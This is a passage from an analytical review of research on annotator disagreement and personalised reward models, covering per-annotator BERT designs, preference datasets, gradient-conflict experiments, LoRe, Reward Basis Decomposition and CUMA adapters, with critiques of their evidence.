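Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (*Will Annotators Disagree?*, 2025) studied which human values people see behind an argument. One person may think that an argument for a multi-party system appeals to equality, and another that it appeals to security. The study used the four of its 39 annotators who had annotated the most arguments in common, and eight frequently chosen values, such as achievement and personal security.

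They trained three designs based on BERT: a separate model for each annotator, a shared model with a head for each annotator, and a single model given an annotator identifier. They used disagreement between the predictions to flag disputed arguments. An appendix gives scores for predicting each person's labels, and the last column of the table averages these over the four people and eight values. That column depends on how the appendix's abbreviations for the three designs are interpreted.

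| Design | F1 for flagging disputed arguments | Average F1 for each person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Annotator heads | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Annotator identifier | 0.32 | 0.54 |

Separate models were best at flagging disagreement but worst at predicting individual annotators' labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing separate models with heads. Separate models probably flag more disagreement because they make different mistakes, so they disagree with one another more often, whether or not the annotators do. In the values study, separate models caught 40% of the disputed cases and heads only 22%, with similar precision. Better detection of disagreement is therefore not evidence that a shared encoder worsened predictions for any annotator.

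The individual scores suggest that sharing helped most where a separate model was weakest. For the annotator whom separate models predicted worst, average F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.43 with heads and 0.48 with an identifier. For the annotator they predicted best, the scores were 0.58 with a separate model, 0.57 with a head and 0.61 with an identifier. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the view that data from other annotators helps a model predict each one.

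Homayounirad and colleagues note that random guessing, with an F1 of 0.51, flagged disputed arguments better than any of these designs. That comparison may be misleading, because the random baseline was probably tested on data with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases, and the three designs on data that had not been balanced this way. The precision of random guesses should equal the share of disputed cases, and it was between 0.51 and 0.55 for every value, although people disputed some values much more than others. A BERT model trained directly to recognise disputed arguments reached an F1 of 0.70, but like the text-only model on the Gab posts, it cannot predict what any one person would say.

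### Heads for groups of similar annotators

Grouping annotators gives each head more labels to train on. *Beyond Majority Voting* measures how often each pair of annotators agrees beyond chance and sorts annotators by this measure into clusters, usually three. Each cluster votes on the label for each text and gets its own head. Agreement is a sensible criterion for sharing a head but not for sharing an encoder, because two people who always disagree may need the same features.

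The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clusters and individual annotators can be compared on only 15 of them. In the other 25, either every annotator labelled every text or there were too few annotators to group. Heads for clusters beat heads for individuals on 11 of the 15, with an average F1 of 64.1 against 57.2.

Three sentiment datasets account for most of this gain. In Nigerian Pidgin, for example, the score rose from 25.1 with individual heads to 62.5 with cluster heads. On the other 12 datasets, the average gain was 1.5 points. Some of the weak results look like failed training. In Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of the texts are neutral, so a model that always predicts "neutral" has an F1 of 26.5. The majority-label model and one of the models of individual annotators both scored exactly 26.5.

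Clustering can still leave some heads with little data. The three Nigerian Pidgin clusters had 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 training texts. The study also scores every model on the whole panel's majority label, so it shows that grouping can help predict a vote, but not that it helps predict individuals' labels. A person who disagrees with the rest of their cluster is outvoted when the cluster's training label is chosen and again when the clusters' predictions are combined.

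### The missing gradient experiment

None of these studies measured the cosine between two annotators' gradients, and a brief literature search found no other study that had. Suitable data exist, though. The 18 annotators of the Gab posts form 153 pairs, and a typical pair labeled about 600 of the same posts, judging by the number of labels per post. The Brexit tweets have more complete labels, but there are far fewer of them.

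A first experiment would train a shared encoder and 18 heads on the plain sum of the losses. At several points during training, the researcher would split the posts that Ruth and Omar have both labelled into two random halves, X and Y, and compute each person's gradient on the encoder from each half. Comparing Ruth's X gradient with her own Y gradient gives the within-person baseline described earlier, and the same goes for Omar. The baselines can also be used to correct the cosine between the two people for noise:

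corrected cosine = cos(Ruth X, Omar Y) / √(cos(Ruth X, Ruth Y) × cos(Omar X, Omar Y))

If the cosine between two annotators' gradients is 0.10 and their baselines are 0.25 and 0.16, the corrected value is 0.50, so their underlying gradients agree much more than the raw cosine indicates. The correction fails when a baseline is close to zero. Some pairs may also have too little data, since only about 9% of the Gab posts count as hateful. Averaging over many random splits would help.

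Repeating the measurement in a pooled model with a single head would show how much of the conflict the separate heads remove.

The experiment also needs held-out accuracy for each person under at least four conditions: a separate model, a shared encoder with a head for each person, a pooled model, and heads with the annotators' names shuffled. Each condition needs its own tuning, and disputed posts should be scored separately. Because hateful posts are rare, the experiment should report the share of each person's hateful labels that the model finds alongside overall accuracy.

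This takes many labels per person. Suppose two models give different answers on 10% of Ruth's posts. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy over n posts is about √(0.1/n), so detecting a difference of two points takes roughly 1,000 test posts. Most Gab annotators probably have enough labels if the test set rotates across training runs so that every post is tested once. The datasets that Mokhberian and colleagues used have 35 to 192 labels per person, which is too few to detect a difference of this size for almost any individual.

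Eighteen annotators are too few to show whether conflict predicts harm. Training a shared encoder on each pair of annotators would give 306 results, one for each annotator with each partner. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues needed 158 minutes to train 18 separate models on 80% of the Gab posts. At that rate, training on all 153 pairs would take about 45 hours for each setting. Each pair would also need the shuffled-label control described earlier.

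The researcher could then compare the corrected cosines with the gains and losses in accuracy. If the two were as weakly related as they seem to be for ordinary tasks, a negative cosine between Ruth and Omar would not be a good reason to give them separate encoders.

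## Whether preference datasets contain stable individual differences

Giving Ruth her own output head makes sense only if she judges new answers by the same standards as the ones she has already rated. For a reward model trained on comparisons, she and Omar must also value different qualities in an answer. A difference in leniency isn't enough, because it shifts the scores of both answers in a comparison equally.

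*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes the possible benefit as a game. A player picks one of two answers, and a randomly chosen user then judges the pick. Let p be the probability that a given user prefers answer A, and let p̄ be the average of p over all users. The best success rates are:

Without knowing the user: max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Knowing the user: the average over users of max(p, 1 − p)

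Suppose users pick the blunt bakery answer 70% of the time overall, so always predicting it is right 70% of the time. Knowing the user raises that accuracy to 100% if 70% of users always pick the blunt answer and the rest never do, but it doesn't help if every user picks it 70% of the time.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Not counting pairs where every preference was slight, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

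The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements. The table gives the most common causes in percent. A pair could have several causes, and four other categories concern refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
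| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |
| Technical difficulty | 10 | 10 |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. But reading a disputed pair only shows how the answers differ, which doesn't establish why two people chose differently. If Omar chose between a long answer and a short one by flipping a coin, his disagreement with Ruth could easily be categorised as "length". Showing that length matters to Omar would require checking whether he also favours short answers on other pairs. The samples were also small. Three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect).

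The table is therefore best read as a list of places where stable differences might exist. Unclear prompts are a weaker candidate than the rest, since annotators might agree if the prompts were clearer.

### Judgements that do not repeat

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotations reflect no settled preference. In PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of ratings where the same person had judged nearly the same thing twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%).

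In 44 of these 136 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to "non-attitudes", where the content gave people little to have a preference about. For example, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these 44 inconsistent cases, so that figure is not an estimate of how many PRISM ratings are meaningless overall.

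A 15-point change in a score also does not necessarily reverse a comparison. If a participant in a generous mood scores every answer 20 points higher, the order stays the same, and a reward model learns only from the order. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would reverse a choice between two answers.

Inconsistency may still distort the results. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

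Repeated comparisons would allow a direct estimate of how much disagreement is stable. Suppose a person's two judgements of a pair are independent, given that person's own p. The chance that the person contradicts themselves is then 2p(1 − p). Averaging over people, and comparing this with the chance that two different people disagree, gives

stable share of disagreement = 1 − (rate of self-contradiction) / (rate of disagreement between people)

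The stable share of disagreement is 100% if people never contradict themselves and zero if they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed with each other 27% of the time. At that rate, 63% of the disagreement would be stable if annotators contradicted themselves 10% of the time, but only 7% would be if they did so 25% of the time. The 32% self-contradiction rate in the small retest described earlier would make the share negative, which is impossible under these assumptions. Both rates need to come from the same people judging the same pairs, and none of the datasets discussed here provides them for comparisons of chatbot answers.

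### Personal weights on a shared basis

Without retests, researchers can ask whether a person's past comparisons help predict their later ones. Most recent methods use some version of this model:

r_u = e(x, y) V w_u

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers, often 4,096 of them, that a language model computes from prompt x and answer y. The matrix V turns this list into K basic scores, the same for everyone, and w_u holds user u's K weights for those scores. With K = 8, each user adds only eight numbers to the model, so a few dozen comparisons might be enough to fit them.

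Suppose the two basic scores measure bluntness and detail. Ruth's weights are 1 and 0.2, and Omar's are −1 and 0.5. If answer A is one unit blunter than B and one unit less detailed, A's lead is 0.8 for Ruth and −1.5 for Omar. The model then predicts that Ruth picks A with 69% probability and Omar with 18%. Learning a new user's weights with V fixed is an ordinary logistic regression.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* trains the language model along with the weights and analyses how well the result should generalise. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. For one fixed model and many raters, the bound on the gap between its loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is about

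√(2g (W/n + B) / m)

where W is the average variance of the loss within a person, B is the variance of the average loss between people, and g depends on the required confidence. With a fixed budget of mn comparisons, the bound is smallest when n = 1, so it favours many raters over many comparisons per rater. But a dataset with one comparison per person cannot reveal whether anyone's preferences are stable, because there is no second judgement to predict. Data that are best for estimating average performance can therefore be useless for testing whether individuals differ.

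The experiments in that study used simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 textual features, such as the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the personal model predicted about 70% of that rater's choices, more than a pooled model did. In a second test, the raters were existing reward models, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The personal model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. Neither experiment shows how much individual people differ, because neither used human raters.

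Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on real people in *LoRe*. Their model keeps the language model frozen and requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. On PRISM, it predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by 40 workers, it predicted 66.5%, compared with 63.7% for the pooled model.

The PRISM gain is surprisingly large given that each participant supplied fewer than four training comparisons on average. Eldagla and colleagues later found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a Python list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than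 the original reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues write that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies, though it is unclear by how much. The published figure is 71%, not 98%, and a pooled model trained on the same faulty text could also have used the punctuation. Still, the PRISM result is not good evidence of individual differences until someone repeats it with corrected data.

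### Removing the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

In the example with Ruth and Omar, the average weights are 0 for bluntness and 0.35 for detail. Ruth's deviations (δ) are 1 and −0.15, and Omar's are −1 and 0.15. Setting every δ to zero after training leaves one reward model for everyone, and the resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contributed. Most comparisons between personalised and pooled models lack this control, so a personalised model may score higher only because its shared part is better trained.

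The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset with about 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. They used embeddings from Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, and held out whole conversation turns for testing. Their model reached about 67% accuracy, three percentage points above Skywork's own score. LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons but only 61% on the test comparisons.

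Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the entire gain over Skywork came from the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues got the same result when they removed the penalty on personal deviations, and again when they looked only at the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons.

They also fitted the shared part on 140 users and tried to adapt it to the other 60. The table gives accuracy in percent.

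| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to a new user never beat the shared direction. With few comparisons, the personal term seems mainly to have fitted noise.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have strong, stable tastes in length, the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. On Community Alignment, always choosing the answer with more words would be right 50.8% of the time. That could mean that few people care about length, or that those who like long answers balance those who like short ones. In the second case, personal weights should have improved the predictions, as long as the embeddings contain usable information about length.

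A method may also find no differences because it cannot detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on the 60 simulated users described earlier, whose tastes were known. A simulated user's own fitted direction predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than another user's direction did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

They then added an artificial preference to the real PRISM embeddings by giving two groups of users opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, test accuracy was 83% with the added preference and 54% without it, so that many comparisons would have been enough to reveal differences of that kind.

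### What the test could have missed

However, the planted preference was strong, at half the median length of the difference between two real answers' embeddings. If a real difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any single direction would carry about 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times larger. Real embeddings are not that even, but Eldagla and colleagues report no test with a weaker signal. They acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

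The frozen embeddings may be a more serious problem. They come from a reward model built to give everyone the same score, so its training did not reward keeping features that matter only to some people. The simulated users could not expose this weakness, because Eldagla and colleagues defined the users' tastes as directions in the same embeddings. An experiment in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* suggests that such embeddings can lose much of the information needed to predict individual preferences. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled model to each simulated rater did no better than the pooled model. Personal weights helped only when the network had learned its features with the raters' identities.

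Scarce data is a more plausible explanation for the PRISM result than for the Community Alignment result. PRISM users had a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. According to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, the collection method also prevented participants from sharing prompts. Differences between people in PRISM are therefore hard to separate from differences between the questions they asked. Community Alignment users had about 15 times as many comparisons in total, and the personal terms still added nothing.

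The study used one reward model and looked only at linear differences. Its averages could hide a few people who gained while others lost a little. It is strong evidence against large individual differences along directions that Skywork already represents, but weaker evidence about what a network trained on these people from the start might learn.

### Positive results with real people

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent result for personal reward models. Its method starts with a model like LoRe's, fitted to each user's comparisons. It then scores a large pool of unlabelled answers, labels the high-confidence ones as liked or disliked by that user, and retrains on both these and the real comparisons.

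Comparisons do not put the scores of answers to different prompts on a common scale, so an extra penalty pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. Without this penalty, training on the unlabelled answers reduced accuracy for the users in the training set.

The table shows the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly in these results and the earlier ones. The last row compares the same model with and without its personal terms.

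| Study | Whose choices | One model for all | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 simulated users | 52.2 | 91.1 |
| Bose and colleagues | 40 Reddit summary workers | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 40 Reddit summary workers | 64.8 | 70.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 38 Chatbot Arena users | 79.2 | 82.0 |
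| Eldagla and colleagues | 200 Community Alignment users | about 67 | about 67 |

The gains are larger for simulated users, whose tastes are consistent because a formula produces them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also reports large gains on PRISM, but most of those judgements came from a language model playing the participants. In each *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) test pair, one answer follows a user's personal rubric and the other violates it. Such tests can show that a model can follow individual preferences, but not that real annotators have them.

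Xu and colleagues never tested their model without its personal terms, so it is unclear how much of the 5.8-point gain on Reddit comes from them. Their ablation suggests that training choices account for much of it. With labelled comparisons alone, their model scored about 69.3%, while LoRe scored 66.5% with the same embeddings, labels and form of reward. That difference is larger than LoRe's advantage over the pooled model, which scored 64.8%. The pooled model was hardly better than Skywork without further training (64.5%), and its results varied by several points between runs. A better-trained pooled model might erase some or all of the 5.8-point gain.

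The Chatbot Arena test has only 571 held-out comparisons, so a gain of 2.8 points is about 16 choices. If two models give different answers on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.3 points. Xu and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for their method's advantage over LoRe, but it covers only variation between five runs, all tested on the same 38 people.

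Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalisation on 28 volunteers. They estimated each volunteer's personal weights from 15 comparisons between pairs of answers. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose an answer rewritten to fit their weights over GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is a better test of usefulness than predicting old choices. But the volunteers did not see answers rewritten to fit someone else's weights or the group's average. If most of them liked shorter answers, for example, one set of weights could have produced the same result.

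### How much disagreement is task-like

Disagreement between two annotators resembles a difference between two tasks only if three increasingly strict conditions hold. Each annotator must make the same choice when shown the same pair again, their choices must follow a pattern that extends to new pairs, and the model must be able to learn that pattern from the available comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* suggests where such patterns might be found but tests none of these conditions.

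On Community Alignment, the share that meets all three is close to zero for a linear model on frozen embeddings. Xu and colleagues' model corrects 16% of the pooled model's errors for the Reddit workers and 14% for the Chatbot Arena users. These percentages would be the shares for those two groups if the whole gain came from individual differences. Part of it comes from better training, so the true shares are probably lower.

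These percentages are shares of prediction errors, not of disagreement itself, and better features could raise them. But they don't support treating most disagreement in preference data as a conflict between tasks. The Reddit data would be a good place to look further because the 40 workers each labelled about 4,000 pairs. That is enough to train a network that takes worker identity as an input, then remove the worker-specific terms or swap them between workers and measure how much accuracy falls.

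## Separate parameters, new people and a single set of values

One person's tastes may be too hard to learn from a few dozen comparisons, but a model might be able to learn how groups of people differ, and each group supplies far more data. A developer could then reserve some parameters for particular groups and share the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system like this in *CUMA* and reported large gains. However, separate parameters leave less data for learning what people have in common, and they allow a model's values to differ from one user to the next. Tests on people whose data was used in training can miss both problems.

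### Adapters chosen by question and profile

CUMA adds eight adapters to each layer of a frozen language model. A second model turns a description of the person, such as their age, religion and country, into 1,024 numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small network called a router combines these numbers with the layer's representation of the text, h, scores the eight adapters and picks the best two. If it picks adapters 3 and 7, the layer computes

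h′ = W₀h + g₃B₃A₃h + g₇B₇A₇h

W₀ holds the frozen weights, each product BA is one adapter's update, and the two weights g add up to 1. Only the chosen adapters receive a gradient from that token. If the router sends Ruth's and Omar's tokens to different adapters, their labels update different adapter weights, although they still share the router.

The main test, WorldValuesBench, uses answers to the World Values Survey from 65 countries. The model must predict which option a person chose, given that person's profile and the survey question. The table gives accuracy in percent for models based on Qwen3-8B. Held-out profiles are combinations of attributes that did not occur in training.

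| Model | Familiar profiles | Held-out profiles |
|---|---|---|
| No training, profile in the prompt | 34.9 | – |
| One adapter | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| HydraLoRA (several adapters, chosen by text alone) | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.5 | – |
| CUMA, router without the profile | 47.1 | – |
| CUMA, all eight adapters mixed | 48.1 | – |
| CUMA | 50.6 | 48.1 |

The prompts in this test include the profile, so all these models apparently received information about who was answering. CUMA beat the single adapter by 10.6 points, and still beat it by 7.0 when its router could not use the profile. Most of the gain therefore comes from having several adapters, or from training them better, while routing people differently based on their profiles adds the other 3.6 points.

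Every adapter receives a gradient from every example in the version that mixes all eight, so conflicting labels can produce conflicting gradients in all of them. Accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with two adapters per token, and Sun and colleagues conclude that strict separation is essential. But the mixed version still beat full fine-tuning by 2.5 points, so strict separation cannot explain that half of CUMA's lead.

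The baselines also look weak. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, a trained single adapter scored 34.3%, while the untrained model scored 37.1% with only the profile in its prompt. Training on several hundred thousand answers should not make a model worse, so a better learning rate might have closed part of the gap. On a second benchmark, Community Alignment, the single adapter's published accuracy is 38.53% on both base models, which is probably a copying error.

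### A theorem about missing information

Sun and colleagues blame "gradient interference" for the poor results of ordinary fine-tuning. Opposing groups, they argue, pull shared parameters towards an average that suits nobody, and they support this with a theorem. It represents answers as points and assumes that each of two groups has a normal distribution of answers, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and population shares π₁ and π₂. The best single normal distribution for the pooled answers then has the mean

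π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

and a larger variance than either group. If half the population answers near 2 on a ten-point scale and half near 9, the fitted curve peaks at 5.5, where hardly anyone answers.

This is correct, but the single curve has no input for the group. Let d be 0 for people in the low group and 1 for people in the high group. A model with mean 2 + 7d fits both groups with two parameters that everyone shares. The theorem shows the error that comes from not conditioning on the person, which is the same error a pooled reward model makes on the bakery question. It does not show that shared parameters fail when the model has the person's profile, which the fine-tuned baselines apparently had.

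The peak in the middle also depends on assuming that the curve has only one peak. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question gives each option its own probability, so even without a profile it can put half its probability on 2, half on 9 and none on 5.

Sun and colleagues report no gradient measurements, so they do not show that groups' gradients conflict in the ordinary models, or that CUMA reduces such conflict. Their indirect evidence is that CUMA's predictions were more decisive than the single adapter's, with an average entropy of 1.17 against 1.38. But a model that predicts badly for any reason will also tend to be uncertain.

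They also measured how much the adapters used by different groups overlap on the same question. The overlap was 76.4% for mathematics problems and 18.2% for survey questions, which they interpret as the router isolating conflicting values. But random routing would produce about the same overlap as they found on survey questions. Two groups that each picked two of eight adapters at random would on average share 25% of their picks, or 18% of all the adapters that either group used. A map of the router's choices is better evidence that it learned something about culture, because countries that sociologists classify together, such as those in the Confucian cluster, appear near one another.

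CUMA also did well on Community Alignment, the dataset where Reward Basis Decomposition found that personal terms added nothing. It predicted which of four answers a user had chosen 57.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for full fine-tuning. The two results need not conflict, because Sun and colleagues tested CUMA without the profile in its router only on the survey questions. Its lead on Community Alignment may therefore come from learning shared preferences better. Survey questions about religion and family also favour using a profile, since countries differ on them more than users are likely to differ over two chatbot answers.

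### New profiles from familiar countries

CUMA lost only 2.5 points on held-out profiles, while HydraLoRA lost 9.1. Sun and colleagues held out particular combinations of attributes, such as age, gender and education within a country, but kept other people from the same countries in training. A model trained without any 55-year-old Thai women with university degrees could still have been trained on many younger Thai women and many Thai graduates. The result therefore suggests that CUMA transfers well to new profiles within familiar countries. Testing transfer to a new country would require leaving out everyone who lives there.

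Here too the baselines did surprisingly badly. The single adapter scored 32.4%, below the 34.9% that the untrained model scored on familiar profiles with the profile in its prompt. Full fine-tuning, the best ordinary method on familiar profiles, was not included in the comparison. CUMA probably does transfer better than these baselines, but its 12-point lead over HydraLoRA may be due more to how the baselines were trained than to CUMA itself.

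Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied models that predict whether a particular person will find a post offensive. They tested how well the models transferred to demographic groups and whole datasets left out of training. Trained models without the person's profile were best at predicting individuals' judgments on both familiar and unseen datasets.

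On the familiar datasets, the version without profiles had an F1 score of 0.357 for individual labels, and the two versions with profiles scored 0.355 and 0.351. Profiles seemed to help when Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a post. The mean squared error of the predicted share of people who found the post offensive fell from 0.120 without profiles to 0.095 and 0.075 with them.

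Their explanation is that personal quirks hide small group differences. If σ² is the variance of the part of a judgement that a profile cannot explain, averaging n judgements reduces that variance to σ²/n, while the differences between groups remain. This is plausible, but a simpler effect could produce the same result. A model without profiles predicts the same yes or no for everyone who rated a post, so its predicted share is always 0% or 100%. Suppose 30% of raters find a post offensive and the model predicts no, for a squared error of 0.09. A model that predicted yes for a random 20% of the raters would have an error of about 0.01, even though its answers were unrelated to who objects. Shuffling the profiles between raters would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

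Even perfect transfer to a new group might not help its members much. In the three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same post. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

### How separation uses up data

Suppose a company has 10,000 comparisons from 500 people, 20 from each, and wants to estimate how often Ruth prefers a blunt answer. The average rate is 70%, and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ruth's own choices give an estimate with a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 10.2 points. The panel's average has a typical error of 10 points, because Ruth may differ from the average person. The best mixture of the two puts this weight on her own choices:

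0.10² / (0.10² + 0.21/20) = 0.49

The table compares these estimates, with the added assumptions that there are five demographic groups of 100 people each and that a person's group explains a tenth of the variance in true rates.

| Estimate of Ruth's rate | Comparisons used | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choices | 20 | 10.2 |
| Her group's average | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Everyone's average | 10,000 | 10.0 |
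| Her own choices mixed with everyone's average | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Partial pooling does much better here than complete separation or complete pooling, which do about equally badly. Ruth's own choices are a better guide than the panel's average only if she supplies more than 21 comparisons. If people's rates varied by only 5 points, she would need more than 84.

A reward model has to learn many such quantities, so it needs much more data. A rank-8 adapter for a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 65,536 parameters, far more than 20 comparisons could determine. A separate adapter for a person who has just joined would have no data, so the model would have to rely on shared parameters or guess from a profile. A narrow shared layer also creates pressure to find common features, which reserved capacity removes.

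Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, compared three degrees of separation: an adapter for each person, one adapter for everyone, and adapters that share one of their two matrices. They used the five people who had contributed the most comparisons to the Reddit summary dataset, with 5,373 training comparisons each. In the partly shared version, person i's update to a weight matrix is

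ΔWᵢ = B Aᵢ

Each person has their own Aᵢ, which picks out features of the input. Everyone shares B, which determines how those features change the layer's output. Sharing B worked better than sharing A for all five people. This arrangement would suit a panel in which Ruth focuses on arithmetic and Omar on tone, because each person's Aᵢ could pick out different features.

For most of the five people, partly shared adapters predicted choices better than fully shared or fully separate ones. The best version reached an average accuracy of 74.65% with Llama-3-8B and 66.93% with GPT-J-6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier method. These margins are small, and part of them may come from choosing the best of three versions, since a different version won on each base model. Both winning versions also began with pooled training, fitting one adapter to everyone's comparisons for up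 to two of the three passes through the data. Each person had more than 5,000 comparisons, which is far from the case of a person with 20.

Liu and colleagues also derive how many comparisons each person must supply. With N people, adapters of rank k and a weight matrix of size d₁ × d₂, the requirement grows in proportion to

Separate adapters: k(d₁ + d₂)

Shared B: k(d₁/N + d₂)

Shared features with a personal weight vector: k(d₁/N + 1)

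For 500 people, k = 32 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, these expressions come to about 262,000, 131,000 and 294. The bounds leave out constants, so the ratios between these values are informative, but the values themselves are not numbers of comparisons. When d₁ and d₂ are equal, sharing B can at most halve the data each person needs, while a personal weight vector needs hundreds of times less data.

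Sharing structure across people introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Liu and colleagues' bound for each person includes the squared distance between the parameters that would suit that person and the closest ones the shared structure allows. This error falls mostly on people with unusual tastes, however many comparisons they supply.

### Whether a panel can prepare a model for newcomers

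In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies when personal weights on shared features lead to the right answers. The central claim is that the users' weight vectors must together span the reward directions that can change which answer is best. If they do, the total loss of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

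The formal condition uses the average of (λᵢ · g)² over users, where λᵢ is user i's weight vector and g is the error in a candidate model's features. If this average is zero, no user's choices can reveal the error. Suppose everyone on a panel gives bluntness exactly twice the weight of arithmetic. Their choices reveal the combined score, 2 × bluntness + arithmetic, but not the two qualities separately. The combined score is enough to serve the panel, but not a newcomer who cares only about arithmetic.

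Kang's theorem covers a fixed set of users, so it doesn't apply to that newcomer. For the existing users, the condition may hold automatically. A model that has the right personal weights and gives everyone the right scores also recommends the right answers, and the theorem's other assumptions seem to exclude the borderline cases. Diversity is needed most for people who join later.

Liu and colleagues write that similar users make the shared matrix easier to learn, which seems to be the opposite advice. But in their formula for the case with one weight vector per person, a panel of identical people would make the bound infinite for any k above 1, because the data could not distinguish the k directions. The bound improves when people differ along the shared directions and gets worse when they differ in other ways. A good panel for newcomers would therefore contain people who weigh the same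 few qualities very differently. Community Alignment may not be such a panel, since nearly all its users weighed the main direction the same way.

### Matters on which people should get the same answer

So far the aim has been to match each person's preferences, but on some matters a model shouldn't do that. It can reasonably give Ruth a blunt verdict on the bakery and Omar a cautious one. It shouldn't give either of them inflated sales forecasts because they enjoy good news, or instructions for making a nerve agent because they find refusals annoying. Honesty protects a user's ability to judge for themselves, and safety limits protect other people, who have no say in the user's preferences. Many cases are less clear, such as how strongly to warn about a legal but risky sport, or how to discuss a religious dispute with a believer.

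OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, offers one way to draw the line. It lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets firm boundaries for everyone. Within those boundaries, and subject to human oversight, its models should serve what people value, ordinarily treating instructions as the clearest signal of what that is.

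This design does not require separate parameters. A single network can follow the request for bluntness in Ruth's prompt while applying the same boundaries to her and Omar. But instructions cover only the preferences people think to state. Personalised reward models are meant to learn the rest.

### Whose ratings shape a model

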